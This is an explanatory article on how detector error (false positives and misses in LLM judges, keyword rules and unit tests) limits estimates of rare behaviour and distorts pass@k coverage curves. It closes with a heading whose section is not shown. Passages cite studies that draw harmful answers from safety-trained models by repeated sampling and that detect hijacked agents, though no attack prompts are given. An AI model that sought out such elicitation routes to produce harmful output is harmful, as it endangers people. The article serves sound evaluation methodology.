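# How classifier and verifier error limits estimates of rare behavior in sampled model outputs

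## Repeated sampling, coverage curves and the detectors behind them

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt therefore yields different outputs on different runs, and some kinds of output appear only once in thousands of runs. Repeated sampling means running one prompt many times to find such rare outputs and estimate how often they occur. Tens of thousands of outputs are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a detector, an automatic procedure that marks each output as showing the behavior or not. If the detector marks outputs by mistake more often than the behavior occurs, most of the marked outputs are errors, and their count is a poor estimate of how often the model shows the behavior.

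Much of the interest in rare outputs comes from the question of whether training adds new behavior to a model or makes common what the base model already produced at a low frequency. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant or to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever its answer passes an automatic check. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with many samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each was given 128 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the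 training had made existing solutions more likely and had added no new ones.

The question is still open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that its trained model beats the base model at both 1 and 256 samples. But its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's reach, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new solutions from a teacher, so the two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The same question arises for unwanted behavior. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt made a model abandon an answer it knew. In one line of models, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The base model therefore already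 did this on some prompts, but a rate of this kind does not show how many of the other prompts would also have led it to do so once in a thousand tries.

### Why one sample per prompt cannot settle it

The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one output sampled from a given prompt shows the behavior. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which defines p as the expected value of B(o), where o is an output drawn from the model's distribution for that prompt and B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if not. If p is 0.001, a single sample will give a 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000, the same result it would give if p were zero.

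Many evaluations use greedy decoding instead of sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a second run repeats the first. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, using both greedy decoding and repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one answer labeled harmful was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

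A model that gives every token some probability, however small, will eventually produce any given output if someone samples it enough. Yue and colleagues concede that even random draws from the token dictionary would eventually hit on a correct solution. Asking whether a model can do something is therefore useful only if the question specifies a frequency. Evaluators have to decide how rare is too rare to count, then measure down to that level.

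### From counts to coverage

The sample budget, k, is the number of outputs drawn per prompt. If each output independently shows the behavior with probability p, the chance that at least one of the k outputs shows it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their model Codex solved one programming problem, which asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, with probability 0.005 per sample. By the formula, ten samples contain a solution about 5% of the time, a hundred samples 39%, and a thousand 99%.

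Coverage, also known as pass@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of k samples shows the behavior or solves the problem. A coverage curve plots that share against k. On Chen and colleagues' set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The curve depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For one of the smaller models in the same study, the best temperature, which controls how random the samples are, was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

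Computing coverage from the average of p over all prompts gives an overestimate. Suppose one prompt has p = 0 and another has p = 0.02. Their average is 0.01, which would give 63% coverage at k = 100. The true figure is 43%, because the first prompt never succeeds and the second succeeds 87% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that the curve computed from the average rate is an upper bound, and that true coverage is below it whenever samples are correlated. If some prompts have p = 0, coverage levels off below 100% no matter how large k is.

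To measure pass@k, one could draw k outputs for each prompt and see whether any succeeds, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw N outputs instead, with N at least as large as k, and count the c outputs that succeed. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k outputs, taken from those N, would contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

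Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the estimate for a whole benchmark is the average over its prompts. With N = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 126 of them exclude the one success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, which matches the chance that a random half of the outputs includes the success. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.41. This shortcut underestimates the true value on average, while the group-counting formula is unbiased.

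With c = 1 the formula reduces to k/N, so a prompt with one success among 10,000 outputs scores 0.1 at k = 1,000 and 1 at k = 10,000. Both scores depend on the label of that one output. If the label is wrong, the prompt's entire contribution to the curve is wrong.

### The first large curves, and why people extend them

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew the first large coverage curves across several kinds of task. They took 10,000 samples per problem on mathematical word problems, formal proofs and competitive programming, and 250 per problem on repairs to real software. Coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming set CodeContests, for example, and coverage for the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on the mathematics set MATH. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries,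 and Brown and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a lack of code in the Pythia training data.

They also found that one formula described most of the curves:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Both constants are negative, since coverage stays below 1 and rises with k. The fit was loose in places and worst on formal proofs. As an illustration, fitting the formula to the two Gemma-2B figures alone gives a of about −8.5 and b of about −0.13. With those values, the formula predicts coverage of roughly 23% at a million samples, a hundred times as many as Brown and colleagues drew.

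For any single prompt, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, much faster than the average failure rate across prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the presence of some prompts with extremely small p, which go on failing long after the rest have succeeded. If the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like p^(β−1), for some positive β, the average failure rate falls like k^(−β), a power law. An exception supports this explanation. When researchers tried to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B, every prompt produced one within the sampling budget, so there was no such tail of hard prompts, and the success rate rose faster than a power law allows. The far end of a coverage curve therefore depends almost entirely on the prompts where the behavior is rarest, which are also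 the prompts where errors make up the largest share of what a detector flags.

People extend these curves past their own samples mainly because sampling costs money. A million outputs for each of 128 problems would mean generating and labeling 128 million outputs. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that companies serve hundreds of millions of users a day, and that both companies and regulators want to know about failures at that scale before they happen. The unbiased estimator is undefined for k above N, so the usual substitute is a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues find several faults in this method. The fitted points all reuse the same samples, so they are not independent. The early part of a curve can also follow a term that later fades out, in which case the line captures the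 wrong trend.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that success counts from n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Using Brown and colleagues' released data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, they calculated that with 16 samples per problem, the share of problems still unsolved at k = 1,000 could be anywhere between 0.003% and 7.6%. The share was 3.1% in the full data. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%, so increasing n can sometimes give a precise estimate. These results all assume that the labels are correct.

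### What sits behind the curve

Coverage curves plot the share of prompts with at least one output that the detector flagged, not B(o) itself. Singh and Singh point out that, for benchmarks in general, changing the scoring program or the program that extracts the answer changes the quantity the experiment measures. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), citing work by Stroebl and colleagues, adds that checking errors limit the gains from further sampling.

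The most reliable detector is a proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. If a proof passes, the theorem holds as written, and the remaining risk is that someone wrote down the wrong theorem. Unit tests, the next most reliable, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass and still fail on an untested input. The tests can also be wrong, and Brown and colleagues found faulty test suites in their own benchmarks. Answer matching ranks third because it compares only the last line of a solution with an answer key and ignores the reasoning. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing, but they consider lucky guesses a real concern in mathematics as k grows, so they, like Brown and colleagues, checked some of the reasoning by hand. All three kinds of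 detector are verifiers, meaning that they check correctness by a fixed procedure.

Many behaviors have no correct answer to check against, so researchers use two weaker kinds of detector: keyword rules, which look for particular words, and judges, which are language models. In one of Jones and colleagues' tests, a keyword rule counts an answer about making chlorine gas as useful if it contains the word "bleach", which could also appear in a safety warning. Angell and colleagues' judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

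Putting the judge last is debatable. A judge can use context and may well tell a warning from a recipe, so on many tasks it probably makes fewer mistakes than a keyword rule. But anyone can read a keyword rule and predict which outputs it will mislabel, while people can find a judge's mistakes only by comparing its labels with better ones.

Two rates describe the mistakes of any detector. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of outputs without the behavior that the detector flags; specificity is 1 − f. Sensitivity, s, is the share of outputs with the behavior that it flags. Suppose a detector labels 10,000 outputs, of which 100 really show the behavior:

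| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behavior absent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Here s = 90/100 = 0.9 and f = 99/9,900 = 0.01. The detector labels almost 99% of the outputs correctly. Yet its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really show the behavior, is only 90/189, or 48%, and anyone who took the flags at face value would report a frequency of 1.9% where the truth is 1%. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" in a looser sense, for how well a method picks out the correct samples from a large collection.)

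Researchers don't know the values in such a table in advance. To estimate f and s, they need a calibration set, meaning outputs with trusted labels. They can also run an audit, checking a chosen subset of the detector's labels with a more trusted method, usually human review. Either way, rarer errors require more checking to measure. A detector with f = 0.0001 wrongly flags, on average, one in 10,000 outputs without the behavior, so a calibration set of a few hundred will probably contain no false flags.

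If the behavior is ten times rarer, with 10 true cases among the 10,000 outputs, the same detector flags 9 of the true cases and about 100 of the other outputs. Precision drops to 8%, and the total of about 109 flags is close to the 100 that would appear if the model never showed the behavior. The detector's false-positive floor is at some lower frequency, below which no one can distinguish its flags from its errors.

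## The smallest frequency a detector can measure

To find where that floor lies, let m be the measured rate, the share of all outputs that the detector flags. An output shows the behavior with probability p, and the detector then flags it with probability s. With probability 1 − p the output lacks the behavior, and the detector then flags it with probability f. Adding the two contributions gives

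m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for screening tests, which are given mostly to healthy people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges and cites a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from test results.

Suppose the behavior appears in one output in 100,000 (p = 0.00001), and the detector has s = 0.9 and f = 0.001, a tenth of the false-positive rate in the earlier table. A million outputs contain 10 true cases. The detector flags 9 of them, along with about 1,000 other outputs. The measured rate is about 0.00101, a hundred times the true frequency, and fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are true cases.

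The formula can also be written as m = f + p·(s − f). As p approaches zero, m approaches f. A model that never showed the behavior would have a measured rate of 0.00100, so the only evidence of the behavior in this model is the difference between 0.00100 and 0.00101.

At these frequencies, missed cases distort the estimate much less than false positives do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks a given policy. They calculate that when p is small, the relative error of the measured rate is about f/p − (1 − s + f). In the example above, false positives inflate the estimate by about 10,000% and misses reduce it by 10%. Misses can reduce the estimate by at most 100%, but the inflation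 from false positives has no upper limit as p falls. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge's instructions to minimize f, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

A detector can be accurate enough to measure a common behavior but not a rare one. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports one to three false positives in 200 checked labels and treats them as negligible, because the judge found state-aligned answers in 10.91% of cases. This is a fair approximation, since even at f = 1.5%, false positives would make up only about an eighth of the flags. If such answers occurred 0.1% of the time, the same f would produce about 15 false flags for every true one.

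### Why more samples do not remove the floor

Taking more samples reduces random error. In the example with a million outputs, the number of flags varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 32, which is enough to hide the 9 true flags. With 100 million outputs, the standard deviation of the measured rate falls to about 0.000003, and the estimate is close to 0.001009. The larger sample therefore estimates m accurately, but m is still about a hundred times p.

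Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in the measured rate come less from sampling error than from the quality of the labels and changes in what people post. Where label quality is the limit, a larger sample alone does not make the estimate more trustworthy.

If researchers knew f exactly, they could subtract it, and the floor would disappear. In the example, the remaining excess is about 9 flags per million outputs, and they would need about 110 million outputs for it to exceed the noise by three standard deviations. A detector with the same sensitivity and no false positives would need only about 330,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one true case. For a fixed f, a behavior ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many outputs.

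In practice, researchers only have an estimate of f. Suppose they know that it lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Subtracting the lower value from the measured rate gives a p of about 0.00012, twelve times the true value. Subtracting the higher value gives a negative number, so p = 0 also fits the data. More samples from the model cannot narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the detector. The smallest frequency the detector can measure is therefore roughly the uncertainty in f divided by s, here about one output in 9,000.

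To measure a frequency as low as one in 100,000, researchers would have to know the detector's false positive rate, f, to within about 0.000009. At 95% confidence, this takes about 47 million trusted negatives (outputs that someone has reliably established not to show the behavior).

All of this concerns counts that no one has checked. People could read the thousand or so flagged outputs from the million-sample run and pick out the 9 true ones, if they could recognize them reliably.

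### What a clean calibration set proves

Many detectors make no false positives on the calibration set, but their true false positive rate f may still be above zero. The chance that n trusted negatives produce no false positives is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A set of n negatives with no false positives therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that f is below about 3/n.

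If a detector flags none of 500 negatives, its false positive rate f could still be as high as 0.6%. Bounding f at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 negatives with no false positives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a similar number for observing rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 trials, an evaluator needs 299,572 trials to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

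The fraction of outputs flagged in the run, m, also puts an upper limit on the false positive rate, f. As long as the detector flags true cases at a higher rate than negatives, m is at least as large as f, so a detector that flags 0.1% of a model's outputs has an f of at most about 0.1% on those outputs. Finding no false positives in a test set of 500 negatives does not lower this limit. However, the limit doesn't help separate true flags from false ones, since every flag could still be an error.

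Requiring two detectors to agree could also lower f. If each had f = 0.001 and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one in a million negatives. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against multiplying error rates this way when two checkers share failure modes. For example, two judges may both mistake fictional recipes for real ones, in which case the second judge removes few of the first one's errors. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate directly would require about three million clean negatives.

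### Why f changes with the model and the prompts

The false-positive rate is an average over all the outputs that lack the behavior, and some of these resemble it much more than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector, with its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% of hard negatives, the harmless runs most easily confused with attacks. A calibration set of only ordinary runs would have given an f less than a third of its value on hard negatives. At a true frequency of 0.1%, only 0.4% of this detector's flags would be correct.

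Different models produce different mixes of easy and hard negatives. At Pinterest, most of the judge's false positives were posts close to the policy line, and few were harmless. A model that writes more borderline answers will get more false flags from the same detector. Something similar happens with code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that Stroebl and colleagues found a model's false-positive rate on unit tests to be strongly correlated with how often it solves the problems at the first attempt.

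*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the change directly for judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect. It reports s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a value of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The margin of error on the lower value included zero. A second judge showed the same pattern, and much of the problem came from the judges accepting Gemma's wrong answers. In mathematics, the values for the two models were closer, and the difference could have been due to chance. Error rates can therefore carry over from one model to another in some subjects, but researchers have to label outputs from both models to find out.

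The prompts also affect a detector's error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used one judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalog. The judge's error rate was 2.3% for the film catalog MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges of harmful answers varied with the model, the method of attack and the topic. Both results combine false positives with misses, so they do not show how much f alone changed. But when the behavior appears once in 100,000 outputs, a change in f of 1 in 100,000 is as large as the rate being measured.

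The easiest way to collect 300,000 trusted negatives is to use outputs that could hardly show the behavior, such as answers to harmless questions or programs written by a very weak model. These outputs are also the least likely to trigger false positives, so the resulting bound on the false positive rate, f, may be far too low for the outputs being studied. Comparisons between a base model and its trained version have the same weakness. If training changes the style of the outputs, it may change f, and the measured rate will then change even if p, the true rate, stays the same.

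### How false positives raise a coverage curve

Coverage counts prompts, so one flagged output changes a prompt's score as much as a thousand would. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the total number of such responses, which could be anything from 4 to 20 out of 1,640. A scoring error on one response could have changed the count of prompts by a quarter.

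To see what false positives do at larger sample budgets, take one prompt. A single output escapes a flag with probability 1 − m, and substituting the formula for m gives

1 − m = 1 − f − p(s − f) = (1 − f) · [1 − p(s − f)/(1 − f)]

If the outputs are independent, all k of them escape with this probability raised to the power k. The apparent uncovered share, meaning the share of prompts without any flagged output, is the average over all prompts. As long as f and s are the same for every prompt, (1 − f)^k is a common factor and can be taken outside the average:

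apparent uncovered share = (1 − f)^k × average of [1 − p(s − f)/(1 − f)]^k

When the detector never misses (s = 1), the average is the true uncovered share. False positives multiply this share by (1 − f)^k, regardless of the model's behavior. With f = 0.0001 and k = 10,000, this factor is about 0.37. If true coverage is 40%, the measured uncovered share is 22% instead of 60%, so coverage appears to be 78%. Nearly half of the prompts counted as covered never produced the behavior in the sample.

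If the behavior never occurs at all, apparent coverage is 1 − (1 − f)^k:

| False-positive rate | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

False positives add at most about k·f to coverage, so k must stay below 0.01/f to keep their contribution under one percentage point. If the only evidence about f is that the detector flagged none of n known negatives, f may be as high as 3/n, and k should be no more than n/300. With 300,000 such negatives, the coverage curve can extend to about 1,000 samples per prompt.

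The errors also accumulate at the far end of the curve, where the only prompts not yet covered are those with the rarest behavior. *NOVA* (2026) describes the same process in a theoretical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge. As valid new findings become rarer while the false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid ones eventually make up most of what the system accepts.

The table assumes that f is the same for every prompt, which is the worst case for a given average. Suppose instead that 1% of prompts have f = 0.01 and the others have f = 0. The average is still 0.0001, but if the behavior never occurs, apparent coverage at k = 10,000 is 1% instead of 63%, because all the false flags fall on the same few prompts. To predict the error in a coverage curve, researchers therefore need to know both the average f and how false positives are spread over the prompts. A calibration set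 with one output from each prompt is poorly suited to measuring that spread.

### How missed cases lower it

Misses have a milder effect, at least when they are random. With no false positives, the uncovered share is the average of (1 − s·p)^k. For small p this is nearly the same as (1 − p)^(s·k), so checking k outputs with the imperfect detector gives about the same coverage as checking s·k outputs with a perfect one. For a prompt with p = 0.001 and a detector with s = 0.5, apparent coverage at 1,000 samples is 39%, compared with a true coverage of 63%, and it reaches 63% at 2,000 samples. Reaching a given coverage takes about 1/s times as many samples, but the coverage eventually reached does not change.

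This changes if the detector never recognizes some form of the behavior. On prompts where the model shows the behavior only in that form, s is effectively zero, and taking more samples will not produce a true flag. If 10% of prompts are like this, apparent coverage cannot rise above 90% without false positives. Brown and colleagues found a small case of this in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Within 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 problems they tested. The answer key for the remaining problem was wrong, so the ceiling was 127/128, or 99.2%.

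On prompts where the model produces both forms the detector recognizes and forms it doesn't, the detector eventually flags a recognized one, so the only effect is a further shift to the right. But a detector's overall sensitivity, say 0.9, isn't enough to tell whether it misses a tenth of the cases on every prompt or all the cases on a tenth of the prompts.

Both kinds of error can affect the same curve. When some prompts produce only a form of the behavior that the detector misses, the curve first levels off too low. False positives on those prompts then raise it towards 100%, and it can pass through the correct value at some k by accident. Agreement at one k is therefore weak evidence that the detector is reliable at another.

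### Why true curves rise slowly and false ones do not

The difference between true and false flags matters most when researchers extend a coverage curve, because true coverage often approaches its limit very slowly. If each sample from a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k samples all fail drops sharply once k passes 1/p. After k samples, prompts with p well above 1/k have almost certainly succeeded at least once, and those with p well below 1/k almost certainly have not. The uncovered share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/k.

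If the share of prompts with p below a small value x is proportional to x^β, setting x = 1/k gives an uncovered share proportional to k^(−β), which is the power law. Taking ten times as many samples cuts the uncovered share to a tenth of its previous value if β = 1, but only to 63% if β = 0.2, because so many prompts then have p near zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can only come from a distribution of this shape near p = 0. They tested the two parts of the theory separately on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each prompt fell exponentially, and in most of the models the distribution of p over prompts had the necessary tail. The reason so many sets of prompts have this tail is less clear. They suggest it may be because people design benchmarks to include a spread of difficulty, and because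 researchers are more likely to write about a curve if it follows a simple law.

A constant f removes the tail from the data. Since m is never less than f, every prompt has a measured rate of at least f, even if its p is zero. Once k passes 1/f, false positives start to cover the remaining prompts exponentially fast. The table below shows what happens when the true uncovered share is k^(−0.2), the detector never misses, and f = 0.0001:

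| Samples per prompt | True coverage | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 77.3% |
| 10,000 | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

Fitting a power law to the apparent uncovered share at 1,000 and 10,000 samples gives an exponent of 0.59 instead of the true 0.2. At a million samples, that fit predicts 99.6% coverage, but the true figure is 93.7%. A fit to the values at 100 and 1,000 samples predicts 95.6%, which is closer because the detector has made few errors at those budgets. So when f is not negligible, adding points at larger k can make a forecast worse.

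Testing the forecast with more samples would not expose the mistake if the same detector labeled them. Apparent coverage at a million samples would be nearly 100%, so the prediction of 99.6% would look accurate or even slightly low.

Schaeffer and colleagues avoid fitting the curve itself. They estimate p for each prompt, fit a distribution to the estimates, and calculate coverage from that distribution. For prompts with no successes in N samples, p is too small to measure, roughly below 1/N, so the method uses only the number of these prompts. It needs far fewer samples than the usual fit, but it depends heavily on how many prompts have no flags. With 10,000 samples and f = 0.0001, a prompt on which the behavior never occurs has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag. The prompt is then no longer counted among those with no successes, and it enters the fit with an apparent p of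 0.0001 or more.

The shape of a coverage curve also does not reliably show whether the flags are true. Fast saturation can be real, as it was in the attacks on Llama 3 8B, but a detector with a constant f would produce a similar curve. False positives can also produce a curve that looks like a power law if f varies between prompts and is close to zero for many of them. The reasoning above then applies to f as it does to p, and the false coverage curve rises slowly too.

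### What a run without flags establishes

A result of zero flags is the only one that false positives cannot distort, because they can only add flags. If the detector flags none of N independent outputs, m is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for a clean calibration set. Because s·p cannot be larger than m, p is below about 3/(s·N). For 10,000 outputs from one prompt and s = 0.9, the bound on p is about one in 3,000.

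The bound is only as accurate as the value of s. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in conversations with transaction agents and flagged nothing in one part of the data. The study concludes that a reader cannot bound the true rate from the judge's rate of 0% alone, without independent human labels. If human labels had established that s was 0.2 for the relevant faults, the bound would be 15/N, which is weaker but still useful. If the judge cannot recognize the kind of fault that occurs, there is no bound. This is hard to rule out for a behavior that no one has yet observed in the model, because there are no true cases on which to measure s. Researchers have to write examples or take them from another model, and the detector may handle those differently.

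The number of outputs can also overstate how much a run has tested. Suppose 100 prompts with 10,000 samples each produce no flags. The million outputs bound the average of p over these prompts at about 3 in a million, divided by s. But with only 100 prompts, the run shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of prompts from the same source would produce a flag in 10,000 samples. Similarity between prompts further reduces how much information the run provides. Kaur calculates that a benchmark made up of groups of 25 related prompts, whose results have a correlation of 0.1, carries about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

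A clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, is weaker evidence when the behavior is rarer. Kaur compares pairs of models on a benchmark of 520 prompts, where one model in each pair misbehaves half as often as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it is only 1.03 times as likely, so it barely helps the evaluator tell which model they have. A model with a rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on such a benchmark 59% of the time.

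A confirmed case settles whether the model can produce the behavior, which no number of clean outputs can do. An unconfirmed flag is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how the researcher found it. In Kaur's analysis, a positive finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the whole procedure yields a false positive. If the researcher chose one output in advance and the detector's false positive rate is 0.001, ε is 0.001 and a flag is strong evidence. If the researcher searched 10,000 outputs for a flag, ε is almost 1, and a flag is almost no evidence until someone has read the output.

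Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. This is true even with a flawless detector, because all the harmful behavior could come from a kind of prompt that is common among users but almost absent from the test.

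## Code checked by unit tests

Unit tests are a useful case because their errors are easy to measure. Researchers can find wrong programs that passed by writing more tests for the same task and running the programs again. The error rates found this way are high compared with the frequencies at the far end of a coverage curve, and the errors include both passing wrong programs and failing correct ones.

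### Faulty tests in the first coverage curves

Brown and colleagues found a different fault in each of their two programming benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects, and the model has to edit the project's code so that a set of tests passes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. But 34 of the issues (11.3%) had flaky tests, which sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same solution. For 30 of the 34, this happened even with the correct solution supplied with the benchmark.

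Flaky tests can lower coverage by failing a correct solution or raise it by passing a wrong one. At large sample budgets they will mostly raise it, because one lucky pass in 250 attempts is enough to count the problem as solved. To limit this, Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times on each solution and took the majority result. A solution that passes 5% of single runs passes this vote only about six times in a million, but one that passes 30% of single runs passes it 8% of the time, so at least one of 250 such solutions would almost certainly pass. When they removed the 34 problems with flaky tests, coverage on the remaining 266 showed the same trend. Flaky tests therefore did not cause the rise in coverage, although this check could not detect wrong solutions that pass every time.

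Faulty tests in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, lower coverage. Of the 122 problems with Python solutions listed as correct, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several right answers to the same input, but the tests accept only one of them. Other tests use inputs that were made by automatically changing the original ones and that break the problem's own rules, for example by using zero where the description specifies a positive integer. A correct program then passes only if it happens to give the expected output. Brown and colleagues did not report a curve without these 35 problems, so the size of the loss is unknown. With 10,000 samples per problem, it may be small if a fair share of correct programs give the expected output.

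### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the practice of generating programs until one passes the tests and then submitting it. They used the original tests of two benchmarks as the verifier: HumanEval (the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex) and MBPP (a set of simple Python tasks). They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks, as the ground truth. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from the early CodeGen to GPT-4o. For one weak model, Command Light, they drew 1,000 per HumanEval task because so many tasks had no passing program.

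The false positives included ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, but CodeGen's program also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other programs dropped duplicates while sorting, mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

If f is above zero, resampling has a ceiling. A sample is correct and passes with probability s·p, and it passes at all with probability m, the measured rate. The user can't tell one passing program from another, so the submitted program is correct with probability

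P(correct | passes) = s·p / m

This is the precision of the tests on that model's programs. More samples make it more likely that something passes, but they do not make a passing program more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the exact accuracy on one task after k samples:

accuracy = (s·p / m) × [1 − (1 − m)^k]

With p = 0.3, s = 1 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 30% with one sample, 73% with five and 80% with ten, and it never exceeds 81%. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate than the weaker model, no matter how many samples the weaker model draws.

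Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and that the relationship was close to linear. Some models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. An ordinary pass@k score would not have shown any of this, because it uses the original tests as both verifier and truth.

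The ceiling applies to the program the user submits. It does not limit what the model can write, since a weak model's samples may contain a correct program even when the first one to pass the tests is wrong.

The extended tests are also imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program is correct if it passes them, and note that any bugs the tests miss would only widen the gaps between models. But extended tests can also fail good programs. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the code for comparing answers broke on large numbers. One of their published false positives raises an error when given an empty list, but the extended tests expect it to return an empty list. They acknowledge that the benchmarks are often unclear about such cases.

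The ceiling also affects forecasts. In a simulation with an average f of 0.1, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem and used it to predict the accuracy of submitted answers at budgets up to 8,192. The predictions were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, because the fitted curve kept rising after true accuracy had leveled off. A method that modeled the verifier's errors was off by 1.9 points. With real CodeContests tests, the power law was off by 2.8 points and the other method by 2.1.

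### The best number of attempts

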